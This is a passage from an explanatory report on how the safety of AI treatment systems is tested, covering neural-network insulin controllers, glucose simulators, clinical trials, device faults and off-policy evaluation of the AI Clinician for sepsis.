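The patient with the most low blood sugar spent 2.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or about 29 minutes a day. These are good results, but Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network for each virtual patient and tested it on that same patient. Training took more than 4,000 simulated days. Training on a real person would therefore take over a decade, with frequent treatment failures that the researchers call intolerable. In practice, a network would have to learn on virtual patients and then treat a real one.

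The networks may also have learned the patients' habits. Insulin delivery for one adolescent peaked about half an hour before breakfast and the morning snack, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network had learned the regular meal times. If this patient skipped breakfast, the network would still deliver insulin for it.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained controllers with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, then tested them on new patients. The tests covered three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups. Controllers that met the limits on the training patients frequently broke them on the new ones. The algorithms limit the average level of unsafe behaviour expected under the training patients' physiology, which does not guarantee safety for someone who absorbs insulin faster.

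### From a glucose forecast to a proof

Kwon and colleagues' remedy is a runtime monitor that they call a shield. A second network forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the controller's most likely actions, and the shield penalises any action whose forecast falls outside its limits. Low glucose begins at 70 mg/dL, but the shield's lower limit is 80 mg/dL to allow for forecasting errors. With two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased time in range by 13–14%.

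Formal verification could use such a forecast to certify that a controller keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL for two hours. Assume the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high during that time. Any dose whose lowest forecast value is at least 80 mg/dL then keeps true glucose at 70 or above. As with the racing car's reachable sets, a verifier would have to prove, for every combination of recent readings and doses within stated limits, that the controller never picks a dose whose forecast falls below 80.

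Kwon and colleagues' shield does not meet these conditions. It makes risky doses less likely but does not rule them out. It stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it repeatedly recommend sugar.

Whether a proof is possible depends largely on the error range. If a network forecasts in five-minute steps, is up to 2 mg/dL too high at each step and carries each error forward in full, the forecast could be 48 mg/dL too high after two hours. The controller would then have to keep every forecast above 118 mg/dL, which is higher than Zhao and colleagues' *ideal* value. With that margin, the controller could hardly bring high glucose back to normal.

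Developers also have to measure the error on past records, in which people mostly took large doses with large meals. A network trained on these records may be accurate for such days but badly wrong about a large dose without food. *Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* (2026) warns that small biases that look acceptable under past dosing can still produce unsafe control under a new policy. A similar problem arises when a car's new way of driving changes how pedestrians move. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a patient-specific network responds plausibly to changes in insulin and food, as well as checking its forecasts.

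### A stability proof that does not rule out lows

De Farias and Bessa proved that their controller is stable. It contains a small neural network with 11 hidden neurons that keeps learning during use, and its target glucose level is 110 mg/dL.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is never negative and that shrinks as the system settles. Here, V is half the squared glucose error plus a term for the distance between the network's current weights and the best possible ones. The controller is based on a very simple equation for glucose, and the network has to make up for everything this equation leaves out, such as meals and the delay of insulin. Let e be the largest error that remains even with the best weights, and λ a positive constant that sets how strongly the controller corrects. The researchers show that

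rate of change of V ≤ −|glucose error| × (λ × |glucose error| − e).

Whenever the glucose error is larger than e/λ, the right-hand side is negative and V falls. According to the proof, glucose therefore eventually settles within e/λ of the target.

De Farias and Bessa set λ to 1 but give no value for e. To exclude glucose below 70 mg/dL, e/λ could be at most 40 mg/dL, but their simulations suggest that it is larger. In a 63-day run with one virtual patient, glucose was above 180 for 4.81% of the time after the learning phase, so the error exceeded 70. Because the limit is the same in both directions, a limit wide enough for those highs would also permit values below 40, which would be an emergency. That patient had no lows, so the controller did much better than such a limit would guarantee.

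The second assumption, that the controller can push glucose up or down as strongly as its formula requires, is harder to defend. A pump cannot deliver a negative amount of insulin, which limits how strongly the controller can raise glucose to prevent lows. When 20 virtual patients switched to the controller after three days on a constant insulin rate, their glucose was below 70 for an average of 0.5% of the time, and the lowest value was 59.9.

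### What thousands of simulated days can certify

Sampling needs no such derivation. By the zero-failure test, 2,995 independent simulated days without a severe low in blood sugar show, with 95% confidence, that such lows occur at a rate below 1 in 1,000 patient-days. Simulating these days at two seconds each takes about one hour and 40 minutes. The certificate is valid for days drawn at random from the simulator's patients and meal plans.

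Zhao and colleagues observed no severe lows in 300 patient-days, which supports an upper limit of about 1% on the daily risk. At that limit, a patient could still have three or four days with a severe low each year. But repeated days with one virtual patient, like repeated encounters at one bus stop, may add little evidence. If they add none, up to 9.5% of similar patients could have severe lows, and only tests on new virtual patients could lower that figure.

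The choice of meals can affect results as much as the choice of controller. Zhao and colleagues found that smaller meals often gave better results. Their virtual adults ate 290 to 400 grams of carbohydrate a day, while those in a competing study, which reported a slightly higher time in range, ate 180 grams.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, tested an adaptive controller without a neural network under harsher conditions after it had done well in the UVA/Padova simulator. They added sensor and pump errors and 12 unannounced meals over three days, with a high carbohydrate intake. The nine virtual adults then spent 10.1% of the time with glucose at or below 50 mg/dL, or almost two and a half hours a day, which a certificate based on the earlier tests would not have revealed.

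Liu and colleagues then made the controller more cautious and had it account for insulin still active in the body. In a test with 100 virtual adults, time in range was 86.0% and the risk of low blood glucose was small. They had excluded one of the ten virtual adults from the first test because this patient's liver produced too little glucose for hours after meals, which led to low blood glucose. Such exclusions also affect simulated failure rates.

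### Exercise and illness

The UVA/Padova simulator can represent unannounced meals, but *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that it does not model physical activity. Even a million simulated days without a low would therefore not test a controller on exercise, which is a common cause of lows. *Generative deep learning for the development of a type 1 diabetes simulator* (Mujahid, Contreras and colleagues, 2024) lists other factors that existing simulators omit, including illness, menstrual cycles, alcohol, sleep disorders and other medication.

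Newer simulators cover some of these. One from 2019 includes aerobic exercise, but its developers built the virtual population from only 20 people's data. In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator with exercise, illness, pump faults and sensor errors, and used it for 212 three-day tests. In one test, the patient takes insulin for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises.

One learned controller is Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model that reviews the patient's data once an hour and operates the insulin pump. In the main comparison, it received no information about meals or other events. It scored 73.5 out of 100, compared with 71.2 for OpenAPS, an open-source program that some people with diabetes use.

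The score combines time in a narrow target range (50%), avoidance of lows (35%) and steadiness (15%). One extra percentage point of time below 70, or about 14 minutes a day, lowers the score by 2.3 points, which a controller can offset by spending 4.7 percentage points more time in the target range. The average score is a reasonable way to compare controllers, but a lead of 2.3 points does not establish that the language model caused fewer lows.

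### Simulated and real lows

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that closed-loop trials found far more episodes of low glucose, the most dangerous outcome, in real patients than in the 2008 simulator's virtual ones. The 2013 version corrected this by making insulin act more strongly at low glucose levels, among other changes. Its developers compared it with 96 glucose curves recorded after meals in 24 people, and the frequency of lows matched well. This supports using the simulator for dinner and breakfast in a supervised trial, but it is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate over months of ordinary life.

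Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton, in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*, made a more demanding comparison using data from a trial in which each participant had tried two automated insulin systems. They built a personal simulator from a participant's days with one system, ran the other system in it, and compared the result with the participant's real results on that second system. The simulated time in range was 84.9% for the system with announced meals and 76.6% for the fully automatic system, compared with real values of 84.3% and 77.4%.

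Time *below* range failed their equivalence test. The data could not show that the simulated lows were close enough to real ones, although they may have been. A related index of low-glucose risk passed. But lows take up so little of the day that even small errors matter. The 0.6-point difference in time in range is negligible, but an error of the same size would raise Zhao and colleagues' 0.75% of time below range to about 1.3%.

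Mujahid and colleagues tried to close the gap between virtual and real patients by learning the simulator from patient data. With a closed-loop controller, their virtual patients behaved more realistically than those of conventional simulators. But the three datasets covered only 49 people, so rare reactions are probably missing.

Personal simulators are already used to adjust treatment. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* describes a six-month randomised trial in which such models helped retune people's automated insulin systems every two weeks. Time in range and long-term glucose levels improved. This average improvement is good evidence that the models are useful for tuning, but they could still miss a particular person's lows after exercise or during an illness.

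## Neural-network insulin pumps tested in people

Researchers at the University of Virginia have used a neural network to control people's insulin doses. They trained it to copy an algorithm they had already tested in people, rather than to develop its own dosing strategy. If the copy is close enough, the evidence for the original should also apply to the network.

### How the copy is trained

The original algorithm, UMPC, uses model predictive control. It uses equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin to forecast a person's glucose levels, then searches for the insulin dose that should keep them closest to the target. The search takes many rounds of calculation.

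To make the copy, the developers ran UMPC on simulated people and recorded its inputs and doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data at about 4.5 million simulated days, or more than 12,000 years, with varied bodies and habits. The network learned to produce the same doses from the same inputs without any search, using what the study's leader, Boris Kovatchev, calls basically "linear algebra and multiplication of matrices" in *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*. It did not keep learning from the people who wore it.

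The argument for reusing the original's evidence has two conditions, much like those of a perception contract:

- For the same inputs, the copy's dose never differs from the original's by more than some amount e.
- The original would still be safe if every one of its doses were off by up to e.

If both conditions hold, the copy is safe wherever the original is. Trials of the original support the second condition only indirectly, because they tested the original's exact doses. The first condition covers every possible history of glucose and insulin, but the developers have measured the difference between the copy and the original only on samples.

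Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, note that model predictive control can perform worse when its equations don't fit a person's insulin sensitivity, meals or activity. A network that matched UMPC perfectly would make the same mistakes as UMPC for that person.

### Fifteen adults in a hotel

The first trial of the copy ran from May to September 2023, according to the registry details on Syfrah (2023), and its results appeared in 2024. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent 18 hours on the network and 18 hours on UMPC, in random order, under supervision in a hotel. Meals and activities were the same in both sessions. Everyone knew which algorithm was running.

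| | Neural network | UMPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

These figures are rounded from Rodrigues and colleagues. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues give 87.5% for UMPC's time in range, a negligible difference. After statistical adjustment, the algorithms' time in range differed by 0.63 percentage points, or about seven minutes in an 18-hour session. Time below 70 differed by about one minute.

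The network needed about one-sixth as much computation as UMPC. On a phone the difference hardly matters, because even UMPC takes only 8.3 milliseconds and a dose is due only every few minutes. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) explains that the saving matters for pumps, which have much weaker processors.

Both algorithms ran throughout the sessions, one controlling the pump and the other running in the background. Given identical inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. This is better evidence that the neural network faithfully copied the other algorithm than the glucose results are, because a person's glucose can vary from day to day even on the same algorithm. The comparison also used real people, whereas the training data came from simulated ones.

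### What 15 people without a severe event can show

The trial had no adverse events. By the zero-failure formula, no severe event in 15 people rules out, at 95% confidence, only per-person risks above

1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18.1%.

To bring the limit down to 1%, the researchers would have needed 299 people without an event.

The limit also applies to a single session of 18 hours. The 15 sessions on the network total 270 hours, or 11.25 days. By the rule of three, seeing no severe events in that time is compatible with an average rate of up to 0.27 a day, or about 97 per person per year. The true rate is almost certainly far lower, but the evidence for that comes almost entirely from the original algorithm's record and how closely the network copies it, not from the trial's count of severe events.

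The participants were also at lower risk than many people with diabetes. All had used Control-IQ, the commercial system, for at least a month. The trial excluded anyone who was pregnant, was being treated for a seizure disorder, or had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the past year. In a supervised hotel, staff could presumably also treat low glucose before it became severe.

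Even the comparison of time below range is weak. According to its registration, the trial was not large enough to formally test whether the network is at least nearly as good as UMPC. Another trial in Rodrigues and colleagues' review illustrates the problem. It compared two systems that adjust insulin for exercise, both with a neural network that can suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose. During a 12-hour session in a clinic, participants had low glucose 1.3% of the time with one system and 2.5% with the other. Although the second figure is nearly twice the first, the p-value was 0.46, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance between two equally safe systems.

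### A network small enough for a pump

The Virginia group has also built AIDANET, a system that can dose for meals that the user hasn't announced. The University of Virginia's *UVA Center for Diabetes Technology Deploys First AI-Driven Artificial Pancreas* (2024) reports that six people used a fully automatic neural-network system in December 2023. The network in a later version of AIDANET takes up about 1/300 of the previous version's storage, so that it could fit into existing pumps.

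ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* lists eight participants. They were to start with about 36 hours in a hotel, with exercise and unannounced meals. They then used the system at home for a week with remote monitoring, and spent another week on their usual treatment. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports results for the six adults who completed both weeks.

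| | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment, seven days | 63.3% | 0.9% |
| AIDANET, seven days | 66.4% | 1.6% |
| AIDANET with carbohydrate counting, one day | 57.1% | 0.6% |
| AIDANET with "Easy Bolus", one day | 70.5% | 1.5% |

The last two rows are single days within the AIDANET week. With Easy Bolus, users tell the system when they eat but not how much. On the other days they announced no meals, and time in range was 67.7%. Matching the usual treatment without any meal information would be a relief for patients. But time below range rose from about 13 to 23 minutes a day, and six people are too few to tell whether the system caused this. Time in range was lowest with carbohydrate counting, although it gives the system the most information. Rodrigues and colleagues mention cautious insulin settings and differences in diet as possible reasons.

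There were no serious adverse events, which for six people leaves a per-person risk of up to 39% over the week.

The researchers also compared the miniature network's small automatic doses with those of the original algorithm. For 99% of doses, the difference was less than 0.0317 units. The doses did not differ when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

The two algorithms' agreement when glucose is below 70 mg/dL is reassuring but probably easy to achieve, since the right dose at that point is usually none. Stopping insulin then is also late, because insulin already delivered keeps acting long after the pump stops. The doses that cause a low are given while glucose is still normal or high, and the two algorithms did differ in that range.

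According to TrialX, AIDANET adjusts insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The remaining 1% is about three doses a day, and the 99% figure doesn't limit how wrong those doses can be. Suppose the network gave half a unit too much three times in a row after a meal. In someone whose glucose falls by 45 mg/dL per unit, the extra 1.5 units would lower it by nearly 70 mg/dL, and that day would still be consistent with the 99% figure. Patients could judge their risk better from the largest single difference and the largest total difference over any three hours.

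### Can small copying errors add up?

The other 285 doses could also do harm if they were all too high or all too low. Feedback normally prevents this. If the copy gives slightly too much insulin, glucose drops, the sensor detects the drop, and the copy gives less, as the original would.

A rough calculation shows how much protection this offers. Suppose each dosing error shifts glucose by e, and a fraction a of any earlier shift remains after each five-minute step. If the errors always point in the same direction, the total shift approaches

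e + ae + a²e + … = e / (1 − a).

Suppose, as before, that one unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, and that feedback removes 2% of a shift every five minutes (about half in three hours). Then a is 0.98 and the total is 50 times the effect of a single error. The calculation leaves out the delay before insulin works, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

For the network in the hotel trial, the average difference of 0.031 units per hour is about 0.0026 units per five minutes. One such error shifts glucose by 0.12 mg/dL. Repeated at every step, it adds up to about 6 mg/dL, which is harmless for most people. For the miniature network, an error of 0.0317 units at every step would add up to about 71 mg/dL, enough to turn a normal level into an emergency. The true total is surely much smaller, because most errors are below this limit and some cancel out, but the 99% figure alone does not rule out a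 shift of 71 mg/dL.

Copying becomes dangerous as a in the formula approaches 1, because the total then grows without limit. The value of a depends on how well the copy responds after its own errors have moved glucose away from where the original would have kept it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described this problem for imitation-trained cars. The Virginia researchers have two defences against it. Their training data cover a wide range of situations, which Simchowitz and colleagues found to be a remedy for fast-growing errors. In the hotel trial, they also ran UMPC in the background while the network controlled the dosing, so the comparison could include situations caused by the network's own doses.

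A proof could go further than either. If the miniature network's 11 kilobytes store each weight in four bytes, it has at most about 2,800 weights, roughly half as many as the racing-car networks that Ivanov and colleagues verified. A verifier might then be able to calculate the highest dose the network can give for, say, any history in which glucose is below 100 and falling. That limit would also cover the three unexplained doses a day. A fixed cap on each dose, enforced by a separate program, would be simpler, but it would have to be high enough to allow doses for meals.

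### The home trial and the step beyond copying

A larger trial of AIDANET, registered as NCT07039617, began on 2 September 2025. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists a target enrollment of 40 adults and four phases of four weeks each. Participants use a commercial automated system in one phase. In the other three, they use AIDANET without meal information, then with it, and finally in whichever way they prefer.

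A registry entry on Syfrah (2025) gives 31 July 2026 as the trial's expected end, but a TrialX record dated 13 May 2026 still listed it as recruiting. Anyone who joined that day would have needed until September to complete all four phases, so the trial has probably overrun. Marc Breton, who led the trial of the miniature network, discussed early AIDANET results at a 2026 conference, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026).

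If all 40 people finish, the trial will provide 3,360 patient-days on AIDANET, 80 times as many as the week with six adults. If there were no severe lows, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their average rate at about one per person every three years. That would be useful, but the number of people may matter more than the number of days, as with repeated days for one virtual patient. Even if none of the 40 people had a severe low, up to 7% of similar patients could still have one within 12 weeks.

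This trial, too, excludes people who had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year. Each participant also needs a companion who knows the emergency procedures and lives with them or within about 30 minutes. The trial will therefore provide little evidence about people who live alone and have frequent severe lows, though they might benefit most from automation.

The researchers are moving away from pure copying. Another trial, described in Syfrah (2024), adds a component trained by reinforcement learning to AIDANET. The new component sets the early insulin dose for a meal using the past three days of glucose and insulin data, whereas the older one used 30 minutes. The trial was planned for 16 people. Kovatchev also wants future networks to keep learning from the person who wears them.

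Both changes could improve treatment, particularly for people whose bodies don't fit the original's equations, but they weaken the argument for reusing the original's evidence. A network that improves on the original has to give different doses, and the original's record does not show whether those doses are safe. If the network keeps learning, a comparison between the two may no longer be accurate a few months later. Regulators would have to decide how much new testing such a change should require.

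### Faults in sensors, pumps and apps

Even a perfect copy can only dose correctly while the rest of the system works, so a safety claim about the algorithm does not cover the hours without automated control. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas)*, 36 adults used a different automated system at home for 12 days without remote monitoring. It was operational 90.2% of the time, leaving more than two hours a day without automated control. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports that an open-source system controlled glucose 95% of the time in 16 adolescents at a residential camp.

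Sensor errors are harder to notice because the system keeps running. Glucose sensors measure the fluid under the skin, where changes appear later than in the blood. If a sensor lags by ten minutes while glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute, it reads 20 mg/dL too high, and the controller may give insulin to someone whose glucose is already becoming too low. The original algorithm would do the same with that reading. The Virginia researchers compared the two algorithms on identical inputs, so a sensor error would not appear as a difference between them.

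In late 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a notice about Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, some of which gave falsely low glucose readings. Abbott's correction covered about three million sensors in the United States. The company had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that may have been linked to the fault.

People who dose by hand may respond to a falsely low glucose reading by eating sugar or skipping insulin. An automated pump would cut insulin, possibly for hours, while its display showed low glucose as the reason. Glucose would then rise, and the lack of insulin could lead to ketoacidosis, in which the blood becomes dangerously acidic. An algorithm that always stops insulin below 70 mg/dL doesn't prevent this, because stopping insulin is the wrong response to a false low.

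Libre 3 sensors are used for automated insulin dosing. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes CamAPS HX, a system without a neural network that uses Libre 3 readings to control the YpsoPump. In the United States, the Libre 3 Plus works with automated pumps such as the iLet and the twiist. The Virginia trials used Dexcom sensors, so this fault could not have affected their results. But it shows why sensor failures are hard to cover with a statistical claim. Abbott traced the fault to one production line, and a trial whose sensors all came from other lines would not have revealed it.

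Pump faults, such as a blocked tube or an empty battery, can stop insulin delivery altogether. This can become dangerous within hours because pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies. In a trial of another automated system, the bionic pancreas, the most common adverse event was high glucose caused by problems with the pump equipment, according to UNC Health.

An app can cause the same failure without changing the dosing algorithm. In 2024, the FDA warned about version 2.7 of Tandem's t:connect iPhone app, which people use with the t:slim X2 pump and Control-IQ. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. Tandem had reported 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April 2024.

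The Virginia trials ran their algorithms on a phone that communicated wirelessly with the pump. If the miniature network ran on the pump instead, a crashed app or a lost phone would no longer interrupt dosing, but the pump would still depend on its battery, its tubing and the sensor's signal.

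## Sepsis treatment policies judged from past hospital records

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In intensive care, doctors support the circulation with fluids from a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, and too much can also do harm, but doctors disagree on the right doses. Sepsis has no good simulator, as Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, so developers can't use virtual patients as they do for insulin. Researchers have instead used hospital records both to learn a treatment policy, which recommends a treatment for each condition a patient may be in, and to estimate how patients would have fared under it. Clinicians decide whether to follow the policy's recommendations.

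### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each record, which covered up to 72 hours, into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted each step into one of 750 patient states using 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions.

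The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another in the records, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They assigned 100 points for a patient's survival and −100 for a death. The learning algorithm then found the action with the highest expected score in each state. The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive-care units. They estimated a median value of 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. If we ignore a small discount for later outcomes, a value V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, or about 8% under the policy and 22% under the doctors. The conversion is rough, since 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital. Cutting deaths by almost two thirds would be extraordinary. The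 researchers note that all attempts at new sepsis treatments in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce deaths.

The AI system described in Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, learned from 13,666 patients' records. Wighton wrote in the announcement that it had learned from about 100,000, but most of the others were used only to test it.

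### Scoring a policy that no doctor followed

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made by others to estimate how a policy would have performed. The AI Clinician's score comes from a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends.

The method is simple when there is only one decision. Suppose doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of 100 similar patients, and the policy would give it to all 100. The method counts each of the 20 treated patients five times, so that they represent all 100, and leaves out the other 80. If 15 of the 20 survived, the estimated survival rate under the policy is 75%.

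For a sequence of decisions, the probability of a whole record is a product with two factors per step. One is the probability that the doctor chooses the recorded action, and the other is the probability that the patient then moves to the recorded next state. A new policy changes only the first factor. Dividing the record's probability under the policy by its probability under the doctors therefore cancels all the patient's responses, which nobody knows exactly, and leaves the weight

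w = [p(a₁|s₁) / d(a₁|s₁)] × … × [p(a_T|s_T) / d(a_T|s_T)].

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and d(a|s) is the probability that the doctors do. The estimated value is the average of w × R over all records, where R is the patient's score. This estimate is right on average, because a record's probability under the doctors, multiplied by w, is its probability under the policy.

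If the policy recommends exactly one action in each state, p is either 1 or 0. A single departure from the recommendations then makes the weight zero and removes the patient from the calculation.

### Fifteen decisions and one record in 33,000

Suppose doctors choose the recommended action half the time at each of 15 decisions. The probability that a patient's record matches the recommendations at all 15 is then (1/2)^15, or 1 in 32,768. Among 17,083 patients, the expected number of matching records is about 0.5, and there is a 59% chance that none matches.

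If no record matches the policy's treatment choices, the estimate is zero, however good the policy is. If exactly one matches and that patient survived, the record has a weight of 32,768 and the estimate is 32,768 × 100 / 17,083, or about 192, even though the scale's maximum is 100.

A high-confidence bound has to allow for such jumps. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the 95% bound for the camera-steered cars, depends on the range of the values being averaged, which here runs from −3.3 million to 3.3 million. With 17,083 patients, the margin at 95% confidence is about 68,000 points, and it doubles with each additional decision. Methods that use the actual spread of the values give tighter bounds, but even the standard error is about 138 points in this example.

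Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100 but biases it. If only one patient's record matches the policy, for instance, the estimate equals that patient's outcome.

The example is realistic. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a similar policy from the same hospital's records. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-authored the paper.

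### The bound behind the claim

To discard fewer records, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that chose the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. Every record therefore has a nonzero weight. But if the 24 actions share the 1% equally, each clinician action that differs from the recommendation makes the policy's factor in the weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, so the records that match the recommendations most closely dominate the result.

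The AI Clinician study calculated uncertainty by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a new set of patients from the existing ones, in which the same patient can appear more than once, and recalculates a policy's estimated value each time. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. The claim that the AI Clinician outperformed doctors rests on the 95% lower bound for its policy's value, which was above the 95% upper bound for the doctors'.

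Bootstrapping works well when many patients contribute, but it cannot produce outcomes that are missing from the data. If 25 patients have all the weight and all of them survived, every new sample has a 100% survival rate and the interval has zero width. By the zero-failure formula, 25 survivors are compatible with a death rate of up to 11.3%. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their interval may be biased, though they consider the method safe enough for healthcare.

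They also built 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest lower bound. Even if no candidate were better than the doctors, about 25 of the 500 bounds would be too high by chance, and choosing the highest bound favours those. Testing the chosen policy on a second data set, as they did, is the right remedy. But the result also depended on how they estimated the doctors' probabilities, d. When they repeated the evaluation with 500 different estimates of d, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

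### What the records have to contain

Importance sampling requires overlap between the policies, meaning that in each state, doctors sometimes took the action the new policy recommends. Without overlap, the algorithm has to extrapolate. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, might be better.

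The AI Clinician could choose only among fairly common actions. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommendation. Limiting the choice to common actions is a sensible precaution for a single decision, but it does little for a sequence. At 5% per step, only 1 record in 8,000 would match for three steps in a row, or about two of the 17,083 records.

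The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 200 patients have identical records, but a doctor at the bedside can tell that half of them are much sicker, perhaps from a change in skin colour.

| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 less sick patients, 10% die | 20 | 80 |
| 100 sicker patients, 50% die | 80 | 20 |
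| Deaths | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Importance sampling would estimate a death rate of 18% for a policy that never gives the drug and 42% for one that always does. The true rate is 30% for both. With more records of the same kind, the confidence intervals would narrow around the wrong numbers. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the data contain every factor that affects both treatment and survival, so researchers have to ask clinicians what they consider when choosing a treatment.

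Information can also get lost when researchers summarise the records. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose blood pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor, all within four hours. The summary for that four-hour step may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so the algorithm could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. The learned policy also depends on the clustering. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their clustering from different random starting points, with 100 states, the new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

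### Giving no drugs also scored well

Jeter and colleagues found that in most of the AI Clinician study's 500 models, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. They argue that the scoring favours policies that avoid hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it hardly counts against a policy that would have done something else.

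They also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. This version suggested no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain that the no-drug policy is scored only on patients who received neither drug, and these are the healthiest. They argue that this cannot have raised the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and different patients, and that one patient's chart is weak evidence. They add that the system is "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

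They are right about the rerun, but their reply about the no-drug policy is less convincing. The AI Clinician may well be free of this bias, but a scoring method that can rank giving no treatment above doctors' care needs support from other evidence.

The 2018 study's other main evidence was that patients died least often when their doses were close to those the AI Clinician recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for obviously bad policies, including one that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so death rates rise with distance from almost any policy that mostly recommends low doses. The comparison also used each patient's average difference in dose, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match, as Komorowski and colleagues themselves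 point out.

As a further check in the reply, Komorowski and colleagues used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' treatment, and 22.47% of them died, compared with 22.5% in the data. This supports the model for treatments that doctors commonly gave, but it is weak evidence about a policy that departs from them.

### Penalties for dangerous doses

Festor and colleagues, again including Komorowski, asked whether the policy recommends doses that are plainly dangerous. With expert clinicians, they defined four such decisions:

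1. Giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure.
2. Giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure.
3. Giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little blood volume.
4. Giving the maximum amount of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much.

They then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each such decision.

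| | Dangerous decisions, out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

This evidence is stronger than the estimated values in one respect. It doesn't depend on how often doctors followed the policy, because checking whether a recommendation is on the list requires only the patient's recorded state. However, the count covers only recommendations, and Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe or dangerous decisions.

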